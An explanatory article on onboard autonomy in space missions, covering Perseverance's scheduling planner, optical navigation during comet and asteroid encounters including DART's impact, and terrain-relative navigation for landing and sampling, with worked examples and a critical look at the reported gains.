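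The energy an activity needs for heating also depends on what else is in the schedule. If two activities use motors in the same heating zone, the second can start while the motors are still warm and needs no preheating. But keeping the motors warm through a long gap might use more energy than letting them cool and reheating them, so OBP has to determine when sharing heat saves energy.

OBP keeps the calculation manageable by dividing the sol into intervals, for example of 15 minutes, and assuming a constant temperature within each. An early design used a numerical search to find when the heaters should start. Chien (2025) says in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the team replaced the search with a lookup table, which always takes the same short time and helped them prove that every scheduling run would end.

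During the sol, OBP compares these predictions with the measured temperatures. It starts the heaters later if the day is warmer than expected and heats for longer if it is colder. Because the rover can correct the error, people can base the plan on realistic temperatures instead of the worst case.

Scheduling sleep is just as important, because Perseverance uses more power when awake than its nuclear source supplies and has to sleep during the sol to recharge. Each unnecessary hour awake drains the battery and loses an hour of charging. The onboard planner (OBP) finds times when the rover can sleep and schedules each shutdown and wakeup. Some heaters can run while the main computer is off, so the rover does not always have to wake up to warm a motor.

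### When the rover makes a new schedule

Five events can make OBP build a new schedule:

- A new plan begins.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or OBP cancels or aborts it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Scheduling can take tens of seconds when the processor is busy, but operators expect activities to start and stop within a couple of seconds of the scheduled time. A separate program, the Plan Controller, therefore acts as the executive. It runs about once a second and can make small changes without generating a new schedule. If the rover is idle and the next activity meets its conditions, the controller "pulls" it forward. If an activity cannot start on time, the controller "pushes" it back, and cancels it if the delay becomes too long.

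The controller runs at high priority on the processor, and the scheduler runs at a lower priority so that its long calculations do not delay more urgent software. The team still ranked the scheduler above the program that chooses paths for the rover's AutoNav. This lets OBP reschedule during a drive, but it may delay AutoNav. The team accepted this because the controller handles small deviations, so OBP needs to reschedule less often.

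The rover also keeps working while OBP calculates, so OBP could reschedule an activity that has already begun. It avoids this with a commit window, a period at the start of each run in which it does not change the existing schedule. If the window lasted 60 seconds and a run began at 13:00, an activity due 30 seconds later would start as planned, and OBP would place activities only from 13:01 onward.

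The window has a fixed length, which must allow for slow runs. If a run finishes in six seconds, the controller can use the rest of the window by starting an activity early. JPL developed a model that predicted how long each run would take so that OBP could adjust the window, but Chien reports that the benefit did not justify the extra flight software and testing.

### A sol with four activities

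In this invented example, a plan runs from 10:00 to 16:00. The battery holds 1,600 watt-hours at the start and must hold at least 1,100 at handover. It gains 80 watt-hours an hour while the rover sleeps and loses 120 while the rover is awake. If the rover slept throughout, the battery would end with 2,080 watt-hours. Each hour awake lowers that total by 200, plus whatever the activity uses.

The activities, in order of priority, are a 90-minute drive, a one-hour panorama, a half-hour laser measurement and an optional half-hour movie to look for dust devils. The last three can happen only after the drive, and only one at a time. The motors warm up while the rover sleeps, and the drive starts at 11:00.

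| Activity | Energy cost (Wh) | Predicted charge at 16:00, first schedule (Wh) | After the panorama ends early (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, with heating | 560 | 1,520 | 1,520 (done) |
| Panorama | 230 | 1,290 | 1,390 (done) |
| Laser measurement | 140 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Dust-devil movie (optional) | 120 | 1,030: does not fit | 1,130: fits |

In the first schedule, the panorama runs from 12:30 to 13:30 and the laser measurement from 13:30 to 14:00. The rover then sleeps. There is plenty of time for the movie, but filming it would leave the battery 70 watt-hours short at handover.

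On Mars, the panorama ends half an hour early, at 13:00. This frees 100 watt-hours, because the rover can spend that half hour asleep later. OBP responds to the early finish by making a new schedule, which moves the laser measurement to 13:00 and adds the movie at 13:30. (The example ignores the few seconds the calculation takes.) The rover still goes to sleep at 14:00, as in the first schedule, but makes one more observation before then.

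The Plan Controller could have started the laser measurement early by itself, but only the scheduler could add the movie, which was not in the first schedule.

### A better schedule that OBP misses

A scheduler that places each activity without regard to those that follow can leave out one that would have fit. Suppose a 30-minute panorama may start at any time between 12:00 and 14:00. A 20-minute cloud movie with a lower priority needs the same camera and must start between 12:00 and 12:20. If OBP places the panorama first and chooses the earliest start, the camera is busy until 12:30, which is too late for the movie to start. Both would fit if the panorama started at 12:20, but OBP will not move it once it is placed.

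The team could solve this on Earth by giving the movie the higher priority. OBP would then place the movie at 12:00 and the panorama at 12:20. Priority therefore expresses how important an activity is and also sets the order in which OBP tries to place activities.

Choosing a good order is harder when nobody knows how long the activities will take. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype tool that simulated many versions of a sol with different activity durations and used the results to set priorities. Operators can also preview a likely outcome because the ground tools simulate the flight software.

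The team accepted the missed schedules mainly because computing time was limited. Trying other arrangements would take longer, and OBP has to produce a schedule on a busy processor while it is still useful. Also, most of Curiosity's idle time came from waiting for fixed start times, and even a simple scheduler can recover that time. Moffi and colleagues write that OBP is "not an optimal planner" and that the team was willing to leave some resources unused. They designed it to address the largest inefficiencies within an existing software architecture.

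### From an accordion to optional activities

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes how JPL introduced OBP in two phases. In the first, activities could start early or late and take more or less time than planned, but they stayed in the order people had chosen. If they all finished early, the rover slept and saved energy for later sols. This phase brought much of the expected energy saving, but the rover could not use the saved energy for extra work in the same sol.

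In the second phase, OBP could reorder activities within the limits people set, and add optional ones. Scientists have found these useful for observing the atmosphere. In one case, the rover recorded a dust-devil movie two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing dust devils.

Several features described in 2022 as future steps were never used on Perseverance. With "switch groups", OBP would have chosen between versions of an activity that used more or fewer resources. "Expanding activities" would have continued until time or energy ran out. The team also dropped spare data capacity as a reason to add activities. Waldram explains that these features were not useful enough to justify testing them and preparing operators to use them.

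The team found a simpler way to lengthen drives. OBP starts a drive as soon as earlier activities have finished and the motors are warm. The drive can continue until a fixed time of day, but its command sequence can end it sooner if the battery runs too low.

Some equipment does not suit a flexible schedule. Switching the small sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which can upset its force measurements or damage it. The team therefore has to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, although OBP would normally let it sleep between them.

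Heated activities that must start within a narrow window cause another problem, because the heating can't run very late. If the window is shorter than 15 minutes, a ground tool adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier. The rover then wakes sooner and uses more energy, which reduces the savings from OBP.

### Energy that is hard to spend

Saving energy does not automatically produce more science, because planners on Earth still use a cautious power model that predicts a lower battery charge than the rover will actually have. They may therefore leave out activities the rover could have managed. By the time they see the actual charge, the battery may be nearly full, with little room to store more energy.

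Once the battery is full, OBP keeps the computer awake to stop the battery from charging past its limit, so the saved energy is used to run an idle rover. Waldram lists remedies including better agreement between the power models, a lower minimum charge, and more optional activities.

Chien reports that in an informal count covering more than 300 sols, from sol 1319 to September 2025, the rover completed 96 percent of its optional activities. These added about 7.7 percent to the number of other activities. The high completion rate may reflect the planners' caution more than OBP's ability to find spare resources. Optional activities depend on leftover resources, so if nearly all of them ran, there was usually something left over, and the team could probably have included more.

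### Two years of use

These are JPL's running totals:

| Up to | Plans | Sols covered | Scheduling runs | Activities requested by people and carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 7,810 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 11,864 |
| December 2025 | over 400 | over 700 | not given | over 12,000 |

The last row comes from the abstract of a later talk with the same title. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) says the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, which matches the rate from the September figures. Those figures show that the mission has relied on OBP for its regular work, but totals like these cannot show how much less the rover would have done with fixed sequences.

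Perseverance collected the sample called Sapphire Canyon on sol 1215, during a three-sol plan that OBP was running. The sample contains features that might be signs of ancient microbes. People had chosen the rock, and OBP scheduled the work.

The benefit was clearer on sols 942 and 947, soon after OBP came into use, when the rover failed to collect a sample. OBP shut the rover down after each failed attempt instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the allotted time. Moffi and colleagues put the saving at about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could try again on the next sol instead of using it to recharge.

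They also credit OBP with nearly 800 metres of additional driving in its first year or so, including up to 75 metres in a single drive. Perseverance had driven 13 kilometres with OBP by the end of January 2025, so the gain was about 6 percent.

SHERLOC, an instrument on the arm that identifies minerals and organic compounds with an ultraviolet laser, works best when it is only just warm enough. With fixed start times, cautious heating often made it warmer than that before it began. Chien and Gaines both say OBP has improved its measurements, because the rover can heat it less and start as soon as it is ready. But SHERLOC has a narrow range of safe temperatures, and Waldram lists it among the equipment that tolerates flexible heating poorly, so flexible timing helps it only if the team limits how much the timing can vary.

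By early 2025, the team had filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission, 25 of them related to Simple Planner. Most of the 25 concerned problems that people caught on Earth before sending a plan. Six involved failed activities, caused more often by errors in the heating instructions prepared on the ground than by OBP's own code. In one case, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and a software flaw made the rover reject the plan file. None of the anomalies made the team go back to fixed sequences.

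### The forecasts and the reported gain

During development, JPL estimated that Simple Planner would shorten Perseverance's prime mission by about 70 sols, or about 7 percent of the planned one and a half Martian years (roughly 1,000 sols). The project originally aimed to begin using OBP 90 days after landing, but it paused the work in April 2020 and resumed it only in May 2022. As a result, OBP took over about 930 sols after landing, too late to save much of the prime mission's time.

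Just before OBP came into use, Verma and colleagues made a more ambitious forecast. They said it could reduce energy use by up to 20 percent and let the rover complete campaigns that combined driving with arm work in 25 percent fewer sols.

OBP has raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026). Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly.

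The 10 percent gain is in productivity, whereas the forecasts were for energy savings, so it does not show that the forecasts were wrong. Productivity could rise by 10 percent with no change in energy use if the rover used all the energy it saved for extra observations. A 20 percent energy saving might also produce very little science if the battery was already full. Moffi and colleagues report consistent energy savings but no overall percentage to compare with the forecast.

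The meaning of the 10 percent also depends on its baseline, which Aerospace America's summary does not give. A comparison of sols before and after October 2023 would include the effects of different terrain, a more experienced team and an ageing power source. Simulating the same sols with fixed start times and the old margins would provide a better baseline because it would isolate OBP's contribution, but the result would depend on how cautious the simulated planners were.

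Most of the evidence for OBP's benefits comes from the people who built it or prepared it for use. They have the best access to the data, but they also decided which benefits to count. The figures for extra drive distance and energy saved after failed samples depend on estimates of what would have happened without OBP, so an outside group would need the original plans and the rover's records to check them.

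## Aiming at comets and asteroids during fast encounters

Rover software can postpone an activity when the rover falls behind schedule, but a spacecraft flying past an asteroid has only one chance to observe it, and its closest view may last only seconds. Controllers on Earth usually don't know the exact time of the encounter in advance. Several spacecraft since 1999 have therefore used their own images to keep a target in view or to steer into it.

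### What a 10-second error does to a picture

Deep Space 1, which had run Remote Agent two months earlier, was due to pass 15 kilometres from the centre of the asteroid Braille on 29 July 1999, at 15.5 kilometres per second. According to JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports*, navigators expected a sideways error of about 3 kilometres. The arrival time was uncertain by 10 to 20 seconds, or roughly 150 to 300 kilometres along the direction of flight.

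The error is larger along the direction of flight because a camera measures direction, not distance. A distant asteroid almost straight ahead looks much the same if it is 155 kilometres closer than expected. The shift in its position in the picture is roughly:

Δθ ≈ b Δs / s²

Here b is the distance at which the spacecraft will pass the asteroid, s is the distance still to go, and Δs is the error in s. The table shows the effect of a 10-second error at Braille, for a detector 256 pixels wide whose pixels each cover 18 microradians (about a thousandth of a degree).

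| Time before closest approach | Distance to go (km) | Shift in the picture (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (last planned correction) | 167,400 | 0.005 |
| 30 minutes | 27,900 | 0.17 |
| 12 minutes | 11,160 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 1,860 | 34 |
| 30 seconds | 465 | about 450 |

The error reaches one pixel only 12 minutes before closest approach. In May, a radio signal's round trip already took more than 13.5 minutes, and the spacecraft had moved farther away since. If it had sent a picture to Earth at that point, the reply would have arrived after the flyby. Software can measure fractions of a pixel, so it could find the error somewhat earlier, but people would still need time to analyse the pictures and prepare commands. Without an update, the asteroid would be well outside the picture 30 seconds before closest approach.

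### Finding a position among the stars

JPL developed optical AutoNav to navigate Deep Space 1 throughout its flight, including encounters. About once a week, it turned the spacecraft toward several asteroids with well-known orbits and photographed each one against the stars. The stars are so distant that their apparent positions hardly change as the spacecraft moves, while an asteroid's apparent position depends on where the spacecraft is.

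Faint asteroids need long exposures, during which the spacecraft's drift smears every point of light into a squiggle of nearly the same shape. AutoNav uses each squiggle as a template to find the others, and the method is designed to locate them to within 0.1 to 0.25 pixels. One pixel of the camera's main detector covers 13 microradians, or 1,950 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres, so a tenth of a pixel is about 195 kilometres at that distance.

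Each picture gives a line of sight, and the spacecraft must be somewhere along it. Lines to asteroids in different directions would cross at the spacecraft if it stood still and the measurements were perfect. Since neither is true, AutoNav fits an orbit to about a month of pictures. In simple form, the measurement equation is:

y = Hx + e

The list y contains the differences, in pixels, between where the asteroids appeared and where AutoNav predicted them. The list x contains the unknown corrections to the spacecraft's estimated position and velocity. H describes how much each correction would shift each image, and e is the measurement error. AutoNav chooses the x that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, a method called weighted least squares:

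x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWy

W gives more weight to the more accurate measurements. The flight version also uses the previous estimate and solves for small accelerations and the strength of the ion engine's thrust.

Suppose the only unknown is how far the spacecraft has drifted sideways. One asteroid is 100 million kilometres away, so a one-pixel shift in its image corresponds to 1,300 kilometres of drift. Another is 300 million kilometres away, so one pixel corresponds to 3,900 kilometres. The first appears 0.5 pixels from its predicted position and the second 0.1 pixels, suggesting drifts of 650 and 390 kilometres. Least squares with equal weights gives 624 kilometres, which is closer to the nearer asteroid's figure because that asteroid's image shifts more for a given drift.

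AutoNav's accuracy depended heavily on the camera. Stray light from the spacecraft leaked into the pictures, and the optics distorted them more than laboratory tests had indicated. Riedel, Bhaskaran and colleagues report in *Autonomous Optical Navigation (AutoNav)* that the initial errors were 10,000 kilometres in position and 7 metres per second in velocity. New software in February and June 1999 gradually reduced these to about 250 kilometres and 0.2 metres per second.

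### Correcting the course and following the target

To correct the course, AutoNav projects the orbit forward to the target and calculates by how much the spacecraft will miss its aim point. Over the last hours, the sideways change in speed that it needs is approximately:

Δv ≈ miss distance / time remaining

Correcting a 10-kilometre error takes a velocity change of about 0.9 metres per second three hours before arrival, but nearly 17 metres per second ten minutes before. Waiting therefore uses more fuel, though it allows the correction to be based on better measurements. AutoNav could fire the engine or thrusters only during periods that controllers had set aside. If the spacecraft was not allowed to point in the required direction, AutoNav split the correction into two burns in permitted directions.

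For the last half hour, AutoNav switches to a simpler tracker that ignores the stars and assumes a constant velocity. In each picture, the tracker finds the target's centre of brightness, the average position of its pixels weighted by their brightness:

c = Σ bᵢpᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here pᵢ is a pixel's position and bᵢ its brightness. If three pixels at positions 1, 2 and 3 have brightnesses of 10, 30 and 60, the centre of brightness is at 2.5, half a pixel from the middle pixel toward the sunlit side of the target.

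The tracker compares this position with its prediction and updates its estimate of where the spacecraft is relative to the target. It sends the result to the software that points the camera. AutoNav also uses the updated arrival time to start command sequences that people wrote beforehand. At Braille, these were scheduled to start 300, 150, 90 and 25 seconds before closest approach.

### Why tracking failed at Braille

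In a rehearsal on 13 July 1999, AutoNav guided the spacecraft to within the required 2.5 kilometres of its aim point and tracked the target until 30 seconds before closest approach. AutoNav could generate simulated pictures for such tests, which could check the calculations and the spacecraft's responses but not the team's assumptions about the real asteroid and detector.

Braille was so faint that the team did not detect it until three days before the encounter, when they added pictures together on Earth. It was about 350 kilometres from its expected position. AutoNav began detecting Braille 17 hours before closest approach, but a programming error then made the software write outside its allotted memory, which put the spacecraft into safe mode. The team recovered the spacecraft in little more than three hours, work that normally took a day or two. They calculated the final course correction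 on Earth, and the spacecraft carried it out six hours before the flyby.

AutoNav then tracked Braille normally until about half an hour before closest approach, when it switched to another detector. Images from the camera's main detector could smear badly when a bright object filled many pixels, and the team believed that detector would be unusable during the final minutes. The second detector had a smaller field of view and responded much more weakly to faint light than the team realised.

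Riedel and colleagues report that the asteroid Braille was also 5 to 10 times fainter than the team had expected, and the detector 4 to 5 times less sensitive. Together, these reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 50. The signal never crossed the threshold that AutoNav used to separate a target from background noise.

Twenty minutes before closest approach, a spike crossed the threshold, probably from a cosmic ray striking the detector. AutoNav mistook this single spike for the asteroid Braille and shifted its aim by a quarter of the detector's field of view. It had no check for whether the signal reappeared in the next picture. Braille was outside the camera's view in nearly all the later pictures, and the spacecraft had not stored earlier ones because it was short of memory.

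JPL later ran the tracker on pictures the main detector had taken after the flyby, and it needed only one to locate Braille accurately. JPL concluded that the encounter would probably have succeeded with that detector. Braille was brighter in those pictures than during the approach, which weakens the test, but AutoNav had been using the same detector successfully before the switch. The cosmic ray was probably not decisive, because JPL thought even well-aimed pictures from the smaller detector would likely have been too faint to use.

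Optical AutoNav worked better during the quiet months that followed. From late September to early November 1999, Deep Space 1 navigated itself without updates from Earth, and JPL's radio navigators could work on other missions. In November, the star tracker that kept the spacecraft oriented failed. The camera had to take over that job, so AutoNav could no longer use it for navigation between encounters.

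### Borrelly and Wild 2

Deep Space 1 passed 2,171 kilometres from comet Borrelly on 22 September 2001. People on Earth navigated the approach by combining radio measurements with pictures from the spacecraft. *Navigation of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft at Borrelly* (Bhaskaran, Riedel and colleagues, 2002) puts the final accuracy at better than 10 kilometres.

The onboard tracker took over the pointing for the last 30 minutes, using the main detector this time and taking about one picture a minute. The spacecraft arrived six seconds earlier than predicted, a difference of about 100 kilometres along its path. It took its sharpest picture of the nucleus, the comet's solid core, about two minutes before closest approach. At that point, a six-second error would have shifted the nucleus's apparent position by about 1.4 degrees. The camera's field of view was only 0.76 degrees wide, so pointing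 based on the ground prediction alone would have missed the nucleus.

Borrelly was an easier target than Braille because it was much brighter and the spacecraft passed it at a greater distance. The successful flyby still tested the part of AutoNav that had failed in 1999, using a real target and a slightly wrong estimate of the arrival time.

The Stardust spacecraft used the same approach at comet Wild 2 on 2 January 2004, passing about 240 kilometres from the nucleus while collecting dust from around the comet. The tracker kept the nucleus in view but did not steer the spacecraft's course. Bhaskaran, Mastrodemos and colleagues describe the encounter in *Optical Navigation for the Stardust Wild 2 Encounter*.

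Bhaskaran counts three spacecraft, on four missions, that used AutoNav after Deep Space 1. Deep Impact used it to hit a comet, and the other missions used it only to track comets during flybys.

### Three corrections before Tempel 1

Deep Impact consisted of two spacecraft that travelled to comet Tempel 1 together. The flyby spacecraft released a 370-kilogram impactor 24 hours before the planned collision, as Blume describes in *Deep Impact Mission Design*. It then moved aside to observe the impact. The impactor used AutoNav to steer into the comet, and the flyby spacecraft used it to point its cameras.

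Navigators estimated that the nucleus measured 14 by 4 kilometres. In the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (2006), one of them recalled that an error of 500 metres could have ended the attempt. AutoNav also had to hit a sunlit part of the nucleus that the flyby spacecraft could see, and aiming at the centre of an irregular body might have missed such a spot.

During the approach, the impactor took a navigation picture every 15 seconds. It could correct its course up to three times, and the first correction was planned for about 100 minutes before impact. For each correction, AutoNav predicted the impactor's path without further thrust and calculated the change in velocity needed to reach the chosen spot.

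On 4 July 2005, the impactor's path changed as follows:

| Corrections made | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| None | Misses the nucleus |
| One | Still misses, at a different point |
| Two | Hits the nucleus |
| Three | Hits a different part of the nucleus |

The impactor struck at about 10 kilometres per second. It would have missed if AutoNav had made only the first correction. Because AutoNav steered repeatedly from new pictures, it could recover from an inaccurate correction if enough time and fuel remained for another.

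### Telling Dimorphos from Didymos

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) of 2022 had a smaller target, Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres wide that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos at a distance of little more than a kilometre. The mission tested whether a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path by hitting it. (NASA's 2005 spacecraft rendezvous test was also abbreviated DART.)

The two asteroids were 11 million kilometres from Earth, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the spacecraft. A radio signal covers that distance in only 37 seconds, so signal delay was a smaller problem than at Braille. But Dimorphos did not appear as a separate object in the camera's images until little more than an hour before impact. People would have had to identify it, calculate corrections and send commands several times in that hour. According to Bhaskaran,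 onboard navigation avoids signal delay, allows faster updates and depends less on people processing pictures.

People still navigated DART for most of its flight. For the last month, the spacecraft photographed Didymos every five hours, and a team on Earth used the pictures to refine the orbits and design course corrections. DART would have missed without their work. About four hours before impact, an onboard system called SMART Nav took control. Its instruction amounted to "hit Dimorphos", according to an APL engineer quoted in Johns Hopkins APL's *SMART Nav*.

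SMART Nav first steered toward Didymos, the only asteroid visible at that stage. It grouped neighbouring bright pixels into "blobs", calculated the centre of each, and followed the blobs from one picture to the next. To find Dimorphos, it used the known orbits to predict where the moonlet should appear relative to Didymos, and searched for a blob there.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 hours 5 minutes | SMART Nav takes control and steers toward Didymos |
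| 73 minutes | It first detects Dimorphos as a blob |
| 68 minutes | It first tracks Dimorphos steadily |
| 50 minutes | It begins steering toward Dimorphos |
| 2.5 minutes | It stops making corrections |

A lower brightness threshold would have revealed Dimorphos 82 minutes before impact, nine minutes sooner than it was detected, but would also have let through more noise. At Braille, the asteroid was too dim to cross the threshold, but a cosmic ray was bright enough. SMART Nav followed blobs through several pictures, so it could reject spikes that appeared in only one.

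Once SMART Nav had a precise lock on Dimorphos, it searched around its own estimate of the moonlet's position and no longer relied on the predicted orbit. It stopped firing the thrusters 2.5 minutes before impact to keep the last pictures sharp, and DART coasted for more than 900 kilometres. A remaining sideways speed of 10 centimetres per second would have moved the impact point by only 15 metres during the coast.

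On 26 September 2022, DART hit Dimorphos within 25 metres of its geometric centre and within 2 metres of the centre of its sunlit shape. The second distance is the better measure of the guidance's accuracy, because SMART Nav aimed at what the camera could see, and sunlight covered only part of the asteroid.

The team had also prepared for a miss. According to Foust's *Applied planetary science*, they would have secured the spacecraft and retrieved its data before looking for another mission, possibly using its experimental electric engine.

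### Flybys in 2025 and 2026

NASA's Lucy spacecraft used onboard tracking when it passed about 960 kilometres from the asteroid Donaldjohanson on 20 April 2025. Its tracking cameras found the asteroid, and the spacecraft turned to keep its instruments pointed at the target. Controllers had programmed it to stop tracking 40 seconds before closest approach because turning any farther would have exposed sensitive instruments to the Sun.

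Japan's Hayabusa2 passed much closer to the asteroid Torifune on 5 July 2026, coming within 800 metres of the centre of the 450-metre asteroid, according to Howells (2026) in *Hayabusa2’s flyby of asteroid Torifune*. The mission took its first navigation picture of Torifune only on 20 June, according to Gough (2026) in *Another Success for Hayabusa 2 as it Completes a Flyby*. The team could not fix the exact course until a few days before the encounter. Jones (2026), in *Scientists told them, 'No, it's too dangerous,' but they did it anyway*, reports heated debate before the team approved such a close pass.

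According to HotHardware's *Japan Captures Stunning Two-Headed Asteroid In Daring Historic Flyby*, controllers programmed Hayabusa2's camera-tracking movements in advance. This can work better on a very close pass, because the target stays almost straight ahead until the last seconds. Half a minute before closest approach to Torifune, at 5 kilometres per second, a 10-second timing error would have shifted the target by about 0.08 degrees, compared with 0.46 degrees at Braille. But at closest approach, Hayabusa2 would have had to turn at nearly 360 degrees per second to follow Torifune, which neither preprogrammed nor onboard tracking could achieve.

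### Fewer choices than a planner

Optical AutoNav and SMART Nav have much narrower tasks than a planner such as Remote Agent's. A planner may have to fit many activities together, and a small change in its goals can produce a quite different plan. A guidance system has one target and can only turn the spacecraft, take pictures, fire the thrusters and, in AutoNav's case, start a sequence that people wrote in advance. During a flyby, the tracker is close to ordinary feedback control. SMART Nav's choice of which blob was Dimorphos was more consequential.

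The result is also easy to score, because engineers can measure how far the spacecraft ended up from its aim point. They can therefore simulate an encounter many thousands of times with different random errors, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. DART's team used this method to test SMART Nav against uncertainties including the asteroids' unknown shapes.

Simulation results apply to the real encounter only if the simulation covers the conditions the spacecraft will meet. Simulations with the expected brightness would not have revealed the problem at Braille, however many were run. DART's team therefore also tested SMART Nav in flight. In one test, SMART Nav tracked Europa as the moon emerged from behind Jupiter, much as Dimorphos would later separate from Didymos in the camera's view. Other tests showed that temperature changes were shifting the alignment between the camera and the star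 tracker, which could have spoiled SMART Nav's aim. The team used the spacecraft's heaters to keep the alignment stable.

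## Landing and touching down with onboard maps

Terrain-relative navigation finds a lander's position by matching pictures taken during the descent to a map stored on board. DART steered toward a bright object on a black background, but a lander's pictures show only ground, and one part of a crater floor can look much like another, so the software first has to work out where the spacecraft is. Perseverance had about 25 seconds to do this when it landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. The rover now finds its position on an orbital map in a similar way, but it can park while it does so.

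In 2004, Spirit and Opportunity became the first landers to use pictures taken during descent. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) calls their Descent Image Motion Estimation System the first terrain-relative system on a real mission. The system estimated how the lander was moving, whereas Perseverance also had to find its place on a map.

### Finding a position while falling

Navigators on Earth can fix a spacecraft's position just before it enters the atmosphere, but NASA explains that the error is too large for precise navigation by the time the spacecraft is 3 kilometres above the ground. Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, gives the design values for the system that corrected it. The Lander Vision System (LVS) could remove an initial error of up to 3.2 kilometres and was expected to be accurate to 40 metres after about 10 seconds. NASA's *Perseverance Heat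 Shield Separates* and a NASA description of the final descent supply the other steps:

| Altitude or time | Planned event |
|---|---|
| 11 km | The parachute opens; about 20 seconds later the heat shield drops and uncovers the camera |
| Up to 4.2 km | LVS starts matching pictures to its map |
| About 10 seconds later | The position error is down to 40 metres |
| 2.1 km | The rover and its descent stage drop out of the backshell, and the engines start |
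| 20 m | The descent stage lowers the rover on cables, 12 seconds before touchdown |

LVS used about one picture a second. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes how it redrew each picture as a view from above, with the same scale and orientation as the map. LVS then moved small patches of the picture across the map to find where each fitted best. A standard score for the fit is the normalised correlation:

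r = Σ (a − ā)(m − m̄) / √[Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (m − m̄)²]

Here a is the brightness of each pixel in the patch, m is the brightness of the map pixel under it, and ā and m̄ are their averages. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a patch has three pixels with brightnesses of 10, 40 and 10, and a row of the map reads 50, 50, 60, 90, 60, 70. The four possible positions score −0.50, −0.28, 1.00 and −0.76. The third position is a perfect match even though the map is brighter there, because the score depends only on the pattern. If LVS had expected the first position, its estimate was wrong by two pixels, or 12 metres on a map with 6-metre pixels. (JPL's page suggests that the map came from the sharp HiRISE camera, but USGS's *Context Camera Orthorectifiedimage Mosaic for Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation* describes the onboard map as a mosaic from another camera, with pixels of about 6 metres.)

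LVS began with a coarse search, using five patches from each of three pictures. Each patch covered about 1.5 kilometres of ground, and LVS looked for it in an area about 12 kilometres wide, which contained some 800,000 possible positions. After narrowing down the position, LVS matched up to 150 patches per picture, each roughly 100 metres across, in much smaller areas.

Some matches are wrong because different places can look alike. LVS therefore rejected outliers, matches that didn't fit with the rest. If four patches put the spacecraft 900 metres east of its expected position and a fifth puts it two kilometres north, the fifth is probably wrong.

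LVS combined the remaining matches with measurements of acceleration and rotation in a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its uncertainty. For a single quantity, the filter works like this:

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the current estimate, z is the new measurement, and P and R are the squares of their uncertainties. If the estimate is uncertain by 100 metres and the measurement by 50, K is 0.8. If a match then places the spacecraft 60 metres east of the estimate, the estimate moves 48 metres east.

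The method works only if the ground looks enough like the map. Johnson lists the conditions LVS was designed for, including a Sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, no more than 150 metres of relief, and a minimum amount of visual detail.

### The safest point within reach

A second program, Safe Target Selection, used the position from LVS to decide where to land. Engineers had made its hazard map before launch, marking the cliffs, rocks and dune fields they could see in orbital images or infer from them. The program picked the safest target the spacecraft could reach within its fuel and other limits (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*, 2022). According to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019), the program could move the landing point by up to 600 metres.

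Suppose the spacecraft is heading for a rocky spot where the map gives a 12 percent risk of a failed landing. One target 250 metres away has a risk of 3 percent, another at 480 metres has 1 percent, and a third at 700 metres has 0.5 percent. The program chooses the target at 480 metres, because the safest one is out of reach. (These figures are invented.)

The software used the descent pictures to work out where it was, but it did not search them for rocks. If the engineers had missed a boulder, the software could have chosen to land on it.

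Perseverance landed 5 metres from the point the software had selected, well within the required 60. Before the landing, Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, predicted an error of 33 metres. They added up errors in choosing the target, in tracking the spacecraft's position after the last LVS update, and in following the planned path. A later analysis of the flight data put the landing error at 8.53 metres or less, close to what pictures of the rover showed.

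Before the landing, JPL's head of entry, descent and landing put the odds of landing safely in a good location at about 85 percent without terrain-relative navigation and 99 percent with it. One success can't confirm the second figure, since a landing without the system would probably have succeeded too. The 5-metre error is better evidence that the navigation worked.

### Touching Bennu and Ryugu

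Four months earlier, NASA's OSIRIS-REx had used pictures of the ground to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu. The mission was designed for a landing area 25 metres in radius, but Bennu turned out to be so rocky that the largest safe areas were at most 8 metres in radius. The team replaced its planned laser guidance with Natural Feature Tracking (NFT).

LVS matched patches of an existing map. NFT instead uses three-dimensional terrain models to draw surface features, then looks for them in the camera's pictures. *Autonomous navigation performance using natural feature tracking* calls this the first use of natural terrain features to guide a spacecraft to a planetary surface through autonomous optical navigation.

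NFT had far more time than LVS. According to OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020), the spacecraft was to leave its orbit 4 hours and 21 minutes before contact and start taking navigation pictures 2 hours and 56 minutes before contact. NASA's *TAG Event* describes the last two burns before contact. The first made the descent steeper, and the second, about 11 minutes later and 54 metres up, slowed the spacecraft and matched its motion to the asteroid's rotation.

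The software had to project the spacecraft's position and velocity forward to predict where it would touch the surface. At a descent speed of 10 centimetres per second, for example, the last 54 metres take nine minutes. A sideways velocity error of 1 centimetre per second would move the contact point by more than 5 metres in that time, which is most of the radius of a safe area.

The software compared the predicted contact point with a hazard map of boulder heights and crater depths. OSIRIS-REx's *Natural Feature Tracking* explains that if the point was in an unsafe area, the spacecraft would back away without instructions from Earth. Bennu's gravity is so weak that the spacecraft could retreat and try again later, an option Perseverance did not have.

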